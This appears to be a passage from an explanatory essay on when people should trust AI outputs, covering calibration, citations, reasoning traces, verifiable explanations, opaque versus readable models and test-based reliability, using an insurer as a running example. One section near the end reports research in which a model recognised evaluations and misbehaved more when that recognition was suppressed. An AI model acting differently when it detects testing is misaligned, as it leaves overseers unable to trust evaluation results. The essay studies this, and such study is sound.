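where *N* is the number of answers, *n*ₖ the number in group *k*, *c*ₖ the average confidence in that group and *a*ₖ the share that are right. Suppose people give 50 answers a 90 per cent chance of being right, and 30 of them are. They give another 50 a 60 per cent chance, and 25 are. The error is 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.60| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.50| = 0.20. On the exam questions, people's calibration error was much larger than the models', mainly because people were overconfident in the answers.

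The other measure, discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored about 0.75 on the exam questions and 0.78 on the trivia questions, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.6. The explanations therefore did not convey most of the information the models had about which of their answers were doubtful.

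In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Across all the models, the briefest responses were about nine words long and gave only an answer and a statement of confidence. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling which were right (discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons).

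The statement of confidence itself strongly affected people's estimates, which were lowest when the model wrote "I am not sure", higher when it wrote "I am somewhat sure", and highest when it wrote "I am sure". To find out what would happen if the wording matched the model's real confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgments in which it happened to match. Among these, calibration and discrimination improved. This is a simulation, since nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose wording consistently reflected its confidence. People who learned that "not sure" was reliable might respond to it more strongly.

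Participants also had to answer the exam questions themselves, and their answers did not become more accurate even when the wording matched. Learning that an answer is doubtful is less useful when there are three others to choose from. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. A warning helps people who can look something up or ask a colleague, which these participants could not do.

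### Relevant and irrelevant citations

Sources might have helped in Kim and colleagues' experiment because people read them or because they made the answer look well referenced. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, varied the relevance of the citations. They invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, some one and some five. The citations were either relevant web pages or pages picked at random from those for other people's questions.

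Participants trusted answers with citations significantly more than answers without, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10 per cent, even though hovering over a citation number to see the address counted as checking.

Ding and colleagues state in their abstract that random citations also raised trust, but their detailed results are less clear-cut. People rated answers with random citations significantly lower than answers with relevant ones. When people checked a random citation, they rated the answer 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citation, a difference that chance could explain. Irrelevant citations therefore seem to raise trust only until people check them.

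People who checked also gave lower ratings. Ding and colleagues interpret this through Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them, which would mean that doubt led people to check. But checking may have caused the doubt, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't show whether citations led to overreliance, because the researchers did not record whether the answers were right.

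### Reading the model's reasoning

Since reasoning models became common, many chatbots have shown users what looks like the model's reasoning. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether this helps people judge when a model is right. They gave high-school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which such people can follow but seldom solve. Each participant saw eight problems, half of which DeepSeek R1 had answered correctly. Participants were split into five groups of 25, each shown a different kind of explanation, and earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether R1 was right.

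| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% |
| Summary of R1's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 56.2% |
| R1's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.4% |

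In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read R1's full reasoning accepted far more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and about the same share of wrong ones. The gap between the shares of right and wrong answers they accepted was as large as with two-sided explanations, which gave arguments for and against. "False trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest, at 47.3 per cent, when people saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanations really helped and that R1's reasoning persuaded people without informing them, but their figures don't support the claim about R1's reasoning.

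The two-sided explanations reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, but this result is tentative. Each group made about 200 judgments, so chance alone could produce an accuracy difference of nearly 10 points between two groups, and the largest difference in the table is less than 7. The study gives some reason to present arguments for and against an answer, but its results are too imprecise to rank the alternatives.

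The study's most interesting result may be what participants thought of the explanations. In 83.0 per cent of cases, they said that the argument for the answer helped them understand how the AI had reached it, compared with 56.5 per cent for the full reasoning. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the argument afterwards. R1's written reasoning may not be faithful either, but R1 wrote it while working towards the answer. Participants preferred the text that was easier to follow, as one would expect if people judge explanations by their plausibility.

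Better presentation might make the real reasoning easier to follow. *ReTrace* (2025) describes a tool that turns raw reasoning text into interactive diagrams. In a study with 18 people, the diagrams improved comprehension and made the task feel less demanding. But readers can understand an argument and still miss its mistake. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) distinguishes between readers' ability to trace how the steps depend on one another, their ability to find a faulty step, and how well their trust fits the evidence they have.

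Users can also reply to a model, so *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures how often their feedback on a wrong answer leads the model to a right one. This is closer to ordinary use than a single judgment of "right" or "wrong", because a user who spots the bad step doesn't have to solve the whole problem.

### When an explanation makes checking cheap

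In some experiments, explanations reduced overreliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh, perhaps unconsciously, the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. Suppose someone earns £1 for a right answer and the AI is wrong a fifth of the time. If checking catches and corrects every error, it gains her 20p per question on average. She won't check if she would pay 50p to avoid the effort, but she will if an explanation reduces that to 10p.

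Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with 731 people in five studies in which a simulated AI helped them find the exit of a maze. For easy mazes, people overrelied on the AI just as much with explanations as without. For harder mazes, explanations reduced overreliance, especially when they were easier to understand. People also overrelied less when a correct answer paid more.

They suggest that earlier experiments found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, reading an argument for one answer to a logic question is hardly quicker than working through the question. On this account, people may accept wrong answers because they judged, often reasonably, that checking wasn't worth their time, and not because they are gullible.

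Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. For example, solving a maze can take a long time, but anyone can follow a highlighted path and see whether it goes through a wall. Without the path, a person would have to solve the maze themselves or trust the AI's answer.

The same style of explanation can let readers check an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. If it calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still doesn't know whether the reviewer criticized everything else.

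To support the argument, Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier studies and classified each explanation by whether it let people verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the pair did not do better than either alone, and in the remaining three, people did as well without the explanations as with them. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, already knowing the results. A stricter test would classify new explanations before running the experiments.

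Explanations often allow only partial verification. If an AI highlights a path through a maze and the path runs through a wall, the AI's reason is bad, but there may still be another way out. A right answer can likewise come with a bad argument, and a user who rejects the answer because of the argument makes a mistake. Some decisions allow hardly any verification because they depend on facts nobody has yet. For example, no explanation can confirm a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

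This is why explanations could help the insurer's staff more with one task than with another. If the chatbot says that a policy covers burst pipes and quotes the clause, they can read the clause to check the answer. If the fraud model flags a letter because the policy was only five weeks old, the handler can confirm the date, but the date doesn't prove that the woman staged the flood, so the handler should treat the explanation only as a place to start investigating.

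Fok and Weld also conclude that when someone is deciding whether to accept an answer, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it helps them check the answer. Claude's account of carrying the 1 doesn't describe how it actually added the numbers, but a reader can still use it to check the sum. A complete list of a model's weights would be perfectly faithful but wouldn't help the reader check anything. Fok and Weld accept that engineers and auditors may need explanations for other purposes.

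### Is accepting a wrong answer always a mistake?

Under the usual definition, a person overrelies on an AI whenever they accept a wrong answer from it. Fok and Weld object that this judges people by something they could not have known. They imagine a person who is right 60 per cent of the time and an AI that is right 99.999 per cent. If she is unsure and accepts the AI's answer, she has acted sensibly, even if this is the one case in 100,000 where the AI is wrong.

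They therefore distinguish outcome-graded reliance, which is appropriate if the answer turns out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate if the person had reason to expect the AI to do better than she would. Suppose the insurer's staff would get only 60 of the 100 policy questions right on their own and cannot tell which of the chatbot's answers are wrong. Their best strategy is to accept all 100. Accepting the 20 wrong answers counts as overreliance when graded by outcome, but no other strategy available to them would have done better.

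An explanation, a source or a warning is useful if it lets staff use a better strategy for deciding which answers to accept. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers matters more than either rate. Staff can always accept more or fewer answers, but to widen the gap they need information about which answers are right.

### Alternatives to an explanation

Stated confidence is easy to show and quick to read. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, showing confidence alone improved accuracy as much as showing confidence and explanations together. But confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still not separate right answers from wrong ones. If the chatbot marked each of its 100 answers "80 per cent sure" and 80 were right, the scores would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the staff find the 20 errors. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment in which confidence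 scores improved people's trust but not their decisions, because people could not tell right from wrong among answers with similar scores.

Links to sources can help people find a specific error, but only if people open the links. Kim and colleagues suggest making the sources more prominent or placing them above the explanation. The insurer could go further and show the relevant clause next to each answer, so that people can check it in a few seconds without clicking. This would be much less helpful if the chatbot had picked the wrong clause. A storm damage clause that mentions £10,000 might reassure someone who is asking about burst pipes and reads only the figure.

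Designers can also force people to think, for example by making them wait before they see an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment in which such measures led people to accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so they gained little overall. Participants did best with the designs they liked least and trusted least. A company that chooses its chatbot's design by customer ratings would probably drop the features that made customers more careful.

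The insurer could combine these methods, depending on the chatbot's confidence. When confidence is low, the chatbot could pass the question to a colleague, since a warning alone doesn't supply the right answer. When confidence is high, it could show the clause without a long justification. Staff would lose some text they find satisfying, and the insurer would have to test whether they caught more errors without it.

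### From short quizzes to daily work

Little was at stake in any of these studies. Kim and colleagues paid every participant $3.75 whether or not the answers were right, and Palod and colleagues offered a bonus of at most $2. According to Jacovi and colleagues, people who risk nothing aren't really trusting the system. People overrelied less when Vasconcelos and colleagues paid more, so low-stakes experiments may exaggerate how careless people would be with a customer's money. But a handler with 60 letters to get through before lunch also has reason not to check the system's answers.

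The experiments were also short. A typical participant in Kim and colleagues' study answered eight questions in about 15 minutes and never learned which answers were right. Someone who used the insurer's chatbot for a year would learn that it answers questions about burst pipes well and questions about travel cover badly, and might then read its explanations differently. The setting can also change what people do. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people who were asked to think aloud while using ChatGPT clicked on sources 63.8 per cent of the time, compared with 25.8 per cent in the large online experiment.

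Most of the models in these experiments are old. Newer ones probably contradict themselves less often, which would remove one of the few cues that helped people catch a wrong answer. They also make fewer mistakes, whereas half the answers that Kim's and Palod's participants saw were wrong. Such experiments don't show how alert people stay when errors are rare.

These experiments with chatbots also did not measure whether the explanations were faithful. Kim and colleagues do not assume that a chatbot's explanation describes how the model reached its answer, although many of the people who used ChatGPT in their preliminary study thought that it did, at least roughly. Faithful explanations might help people more, but people would have to be able to recognise them as faithful. Palod and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw only one kind of explanation rated answers with unfaithful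 explanations as just as trustworthy as answers with genuine ones.

The insurer could test some of this on its own staff, but overreliance is hard to measure when the chatbot is rarely wrong. If 2 per cent of its answers are wrong, 1,000 answers contain only 20 errors. If staff accepted 10 of these without explanations and 14 of another 20 with them, the difference could easily be due to chance. The insurer would need several times as many errors, so it would have to write wrong answers itself, mix them with the chatbot's real ones in a training exercise, and count how many of the wrong ones staff accept.

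## Can an output deserve trust if nobody understands the model?

The insurer's staff can read a clause that the chatbot quotes, but they have nothing comparable to read when the fraud model flags a letter, and even the model's developer can't fully explain the score. According to *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), people may have little reason to trust such an opaque system, because its workings are likely to remain a mystery, which makes it always partly unpredictable. But people trust many things whose workings they don't know, including their doctors' judgement, often with good reason.

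### Two ways to trust a doctor

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish intrinsic trust, which comes from how a model reasons, from extrinsic trust, which comes from how it behaves. In their example, a patient might trust a doctor intrinsically because he supports his advice with respected studies, or extrinsically because he has made correct diagnoses for years or graduated from a school with rigorous examinations. Either kind of trust is warranted if the model's real ability causes it.

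For intrinsic trust, the user must understand the model's true reasoning process, and that process must match her beliefs about how to reason about the task. A plausible but unfaithful explanation doesn't meet the first condition. A small decision tree for diagnosing a rare disease does, but most people still wouldn't have intrinsic trust in it, because they can follow every branch without knowing whether the branches make medical sense.

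The user doesn't have to understand everything. A patient needn't follow the studies behind her doctor's advice, as long as she knows that they are respectable and support it. Similarly, a handler might want to know that the number of commas in a letter doesn't affect the score the model gives it. If an engineer could establish this, the handler would have some grounds for intrinsic trust, even though most of the model remained unexplained.

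Extrinsic trust requires a model that can do the job and an evaluation that only a capable model could pass. The evidence can be an expert's opinion, the model's record in use, or a test set. Researchers can design a test set for a single contract, such as equal treatment of different races. Jacovi and colleagues add that data support a conclusion only if they are accurate and representative, conditions don't change much afterwards, and the metric captures what the contract requires.

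The handler's two-year record meets these conditions less well than it seems, because investigators look only at flagged letters. Of 1,000 letters, 20 were fraudulent and the model flagged 18, so the insurer paid the other two without learning of its mistake. If fraudsters invented a trick that the model never caught, the missed frauds could rise from two to twelve while the handler's record stayed the same. The insurer would have to investigate a random sample of unflagged letters to discover the increase.

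### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. For decades they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Defenders of opaque models see these drugs as evidence that people can have good reason to rely on something they can't explain.

Defenders of opaque models argue from three premises. A well-run trial can show that a treatment works without showing how. Where people know little about the underlying causes, trial results are more dependable than theories about mechanisms. And patients suffer if doctors prefer a less accurate method because it is easier to understand. If an opaque system finds 95 of 100 tumours and a readable one finds 90, choosing the readable one means missing five more tumours. The defenders conclude that regulators should require careful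 testing for each use rather than an explanation.

Medical history supports the second premise. For a long time, surgeons removed as much breast tissue as they could, on the theory that this would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was wrong. Researchers also gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer to try to prevent it. They stopped the trial when more of these people were developing cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

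However, a correct diagnosis helps a patient only if the doctor acts on it sensibly and the patient accepts the treatment. A less accurate system could therefore lead to better health if doctors used its output better, but the experiments on explanations give little reason to assume that this usually happens.

A more serious problem arises when researchers test a model for one purpose and people use it for another. Researchers trained models on hospital records to predict deaths from pneumonia and found that patients with asthma appeared to be at lower risk than others. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment improved their chances. But a hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home would have turned away patients who badly needed care.

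Advocates of readable models point out that measuring accuracy on past records did not reveal this problem. Defenders of opaque models reply that the researchers had tested how well the models predicted death under existing care, but nobody had tested whether the models could decide who needed care. The defenders are right about the mistake, but the researchers noticed it because one of their models was a readable list of rules, so readability helped them discover which test was missing.

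The comparison with drugs supports trust in a fixed model with a narrow, tested task, such as sorting X-ray reports, much more strongly than trust in a general chatbot. Aspirin contains the same molecule from year to year, and doctors prescribe it for a limited set of conditions, whereas a developer can replace a chatbot's model overnight and users can ask it anything.

### Reliability instead of inspection

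Philosophers of science faced a similar problem with computer simulations, which perform more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime. Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person if she doesn't know every element of the process that bears on whether its result is justified. If justified belief required checking every step, nobody could justifiably believe the results of large simulations.

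Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, reject the requirement that someone understand the model. They build on Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Under their "computational reliabilism", a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time. One success isn't enough, because it could be luck. In Goldman's example, a good espresso makes another good cup more likely if it came from a reliable machine, but not if a bad machine produced it by chance.

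The researcher still needs grounds for thinking that the simulation is reliable, and Durán and Formanek describe four sources of them:

- Verification shows that a program correctly solves the equations it is supposed to solve, and validation shows that its results match the world.
- Robustness analysis shows whether models with different structures give the same result.
- A history of successes and failures shows how similar methods have performed.
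- Expert knowledge also counts, but Durán and Formanek consider it a rather weak source by itself.

These sources need justification in turn, and Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where the chain ends. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* discusses their account and stresses that the people responsible for a system can't simply assume its results are correct, since an error could have serious moral and legal consequences.

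A language model gets less support from these sources than a simulation does. An engineer can't verify the insurer's model against equations for "suspicious letter", because there are none, so she has to depend on validation. She could also check whether several models agree. If three models each misjudge 10 per cent of letters and their errors are independent, all three will misjudge the same letter only 0.1 per cent of the time. But companies train their models on much of the same text, so the errors may not be independent. If the three models made exactly the same errors, the figure would be 10 per cent, and she would learn nothing from their agreement.

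In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends the account to machine learning and argues that a high test score doesn't establish reliability. His example is a 2016 neural network by Wu and Zhang that sorted more than 1,850 ID photos into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It scored 0.954 on a measure of how well it ranked one group above the other, where guessing gives 0.5. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggests that the original network had found a real pattern in the photos.

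Durán still considers the network unreliable. He notes that developers can produce high accuracy through their choice of data and settings, and that Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the planets' positions well although it was wrong about how they move. He holds that reliability also depends on sound scientific practice and scrutiny by a research community. His verdict is sensible, but it makes reliabilism more demanding than it first appears. People can doubt the network without looking inside it, but they need to know something about crime and about what a conviction records.

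In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that the term "interpretability" is too imprecise to tell us when a model has it, and that people usually want it for some further purpose, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination. Since they can often achieve that purpose by other means, she thinks they should pursue it directly. For example, an insurer worried about bias against foreign surnames could change the surnames on its test letters and compare the scores. This is good advice for faults that show up in tests, but it doesn't help much with a mechanism that affects one letter in 10,000. An engineer might have a better chance of finding that mechanism if she could read the model.

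### Simple models for serious decisions

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that developers should stop trying to explain opaque models used for high-stakes decisions and build readable ones instead. She reasoned that an explanation added afterwards can't be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would be the model itself, and that partly wrong explanations are unacceptable when they affect someone's liberty or health. She also argued that simple models are often about as accurate as complicated ones when the data are a table of meaningful facts, such as age and number of previous arrests.

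Jacovi and Goldberg reply that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has tested it, as the dispute over attention weights showed. This counts against developers who call a large network interpretable because one of its parts produces readable numbers, but it doesn't refute Rudin's case for a list of three rules, which anyone can apply by hand.

Rudin's premise about accuracy doesn't cover claim letters, because no short list of rules can read prose as well as a language model. But the insurer could use a language model only to fill in a form with the date the policy began, the size of the claim and whether the customer enclosed receipts. A simple formula could then give two points for a policy under three months old, one for a claim over £5,000 and one for missing receipts, and flag any letter with three points or more. If the woman with the flooded kitchen claimed £6,000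 and enclosed her receipts, she would get three points, two for the age of her policy and one for the size of her claim, and she and the handler could check each of them against her letter.

The formula might catch fewer frauds, because it uses only what is on the form. It could also pass on errors from the language model. If the model missed receipts more often in badly spelled letters, bad spelling would still lead to more flags, even though spelling isn't part of the formula. The insurer would have to test the form entries as carefully as it would have tested the flags, but the entries would be easier to test, since anyone with the letter can see whether there is a receipt.

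### What a good record can't provide

Even if the insurer's flags were right 99 per cent of the time, the claimant could be one of the exceptions. To contest the flag, she would need to know the reason for it, which the success rate doesn't provide. If people are entitled to a reason when a decision harms them, as European law partly recognises, accuracy alone isn't enough.

This objection seems right, but it supports explaining the output, not understanding the whole model. The insurer can explain the flag just by testing altered copies of her letter. The objection also shows why the comparison with medicine works better for diagnosis than for refusals. A patient mainly wants a treatment that works, while a claimant may want to challenge the decision.

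A good record also gives little guidance on what to do when a model starts to fail. Durán's defence of reliability, *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025), has to contend with a complaint it quotes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl says that deep learning gives the right results most of the time, but when it fails, people can't tell whether the fault is in the program, the method or a changed environment. An insurer that knows only its model's success rate can stop using the model, but has little idea how to repair it.

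Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his co-author West worry about losing this kind of understanding on a much larger scale. AI systems now help design and refine other AI systems in cycles that "can outpace human understanding", they say in TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*. Performance may improve while people understand less and less about why. Horvitz and West argue that even partial understanding is useful, especially if it reveals risks before they become too deeply embedded to undo. They suggest that systems that contribute to their own development should also generate explanations.

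The argument would apply even if today's systems were reliable. People who can measure only results can reject a system that fails their tests, but they are poorly placed to guide its development or think of the next test. The proposed remedy, having AI systems explain their own work, is weaker than the argument because those explanations may be as unfaithful as a chatbot's explanation of its answer.

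### Three hundred letters without a mistake

Testing can give strong assurance without any knowledge of the mechanism. Suppose the insurer tries its model on 300 letters and finds no mistakes. If the model's true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

For a failure rate of 1 per cent, the probability is 0.049, and it is smaller for higher rates. The insurer can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. After *n* trials without a failure, the upper bound is approximately 3/*n*. A bound of 0.1 per cent therefore requires about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a bound of one in 100,000 requires about 300,000.

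The calculation requires independent trials. If the 300 letters were ten rewordings each of 30 originals, they might provide little more evidence than 30 trials, and 30 clean trials give a bound of nearly 10 per cent. The letters must also resemble those the model will read in future, and this condition is particularly hard to meet with language models.

**Open-ended use.** Suppose 5 per cent of next year's letters are of a kind that nobody tested, such as claims for damage by electric-car chargers. The model might get all of these wrong. Even if the 1 per cent bound holds for the other letters, the overall failure rate could then be as high as 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100, or about 6 per cent. The insurer can at least list the kinds of claim it expects, but the developer of a general chatbot can't list everything people will ask.

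The insurer's 300 trials are evidence about the version it tested. *Update Opacity* (2026) takes its title from Hatherley's term for cases in which experts can't say why, in general, a new version gives a different output from the old one for the same input. Suppose an updated model no longer flags nine letters that the old version flagged. The insurer can repeat its tests and calculate a new bound without knowing why. But a handler who relied on the old flags can't tell whether the update corrected nine errors or introduced nine, and she may not have the time or authority to find out.

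Testing can miss rare, severe failures. A model that makes a disastrous mistake once in 5,000 letters has a 94 per cent chance of getting through 300 trials without one. If the insurer receives 100,000 letters a year, it should expect about 20 such mistakes. Humphreys argued that a single sufficiently serious error can be a reason to stop regarding an algorithm as reliable, however little it changes the success rate.

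Durán illustrates the objection with the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost about 37 seconds into its flight. Its guidance software failed because the rocket's horizontal velocity was too large to store as a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked, without adequately checking that it suited the new rocket's flight path.

Durán replies that such errors occur when some indicator of reliability is inadequate, incorrect or missing. The Ariane 5 engineers lacked a formal check of the software, which would have found the fault. He therefore wants to set conditions for suspending or revising a judgement of reliability, rather than abandon reliabilism after every serious error. This answer works well for the rocket, because the engineers knew what the software was supposed to compute. It is less helpful for a language model, which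 has no such specification. A critic can always name a missing indicator after a disaster, but the insurer needs to know beforehand which ones it lacks.

**Models that recognise tests.** The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in some of Anthropic's tests, but misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases when researchers suppressed its internal representation of being tested. That figure comes from an altered model, so it doesn't show how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in ordinary use. A model that misbehaved in 8 per cent of all cases would have less than one chance in ten billion of passing 300 independent tests by luck, but one that behaves well because it recognises tests can pass any number of them.

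Anthropic's readings of Claude's activations suggested that in 10 of 16 evaluations, the model recognised that it was being tested more than 5 per cent of the time. Recognition doesn't always change behaviour, but testers can't assume that a model that behaves well in a test will do so elsewhere. Extrinsic trust in a clean result may therefore depend on knowing something about the model's internals.

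### Outputs that people can check

Some outputs need little of this evidence because people can check them directly. A mathematician can follow each step of a proof that a model writes, and a proof-checking program can do the same if the proof is in a formal language. A reader can compare a quoted clause with the policy. These checks work equally well whether the model reasoned carefully, copied from its training data or guessed.

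Reliabilists can treat the model and the checker as a single process. Suppose a model produces 1,000 proofs, of which 200 are wrong, and a checker accepts every correct proof and catches 99 per cent of the wrong ones. It accepts 802 proofs, including two wrong ones, so the error rate falls from 20 per cent to about 0.25 per cent. Proofs can also satisfy people who insist on understanding, because a reader who follows a proof has reasons to believe the theorem even if she understands nothing about the model that wrote it.

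However, a check only justifies trust in what was checked. A valid proof can prove a slightly different theorem from the one the user wanted. A chatbot can quote a clause of an insurance policy accurately but leave out an exclusion on the next page. An employee who checks the quotation then has good reason to trust it, but not the conclusion that the policy covers the damage.

Nobody can check the fraud flag in this way, because the letter doesn't contain the answer. Reliabilists would accept the flag as a reason to investigate if the model had a sound record on similar letters and the insurer kept testing each new version. They would not accept it as proof, since only 27 per cent of the flagged letters were fraudulent. Rudin's argument supports using a readable scoring formula, and the claimant's right to contest the decision supports giving a tested reason whichever system the insurer uses.

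Readers can only partly check a summary. If a language model condenses a claimant's 200-page file into one page, the person handling the claim can compare each statement with the file. But she would have to read all 200 pages to find out whether the model omitted something important. To judge the risk of omissions without doing that, she has to rely on how the model performed on files that someone did read in full.
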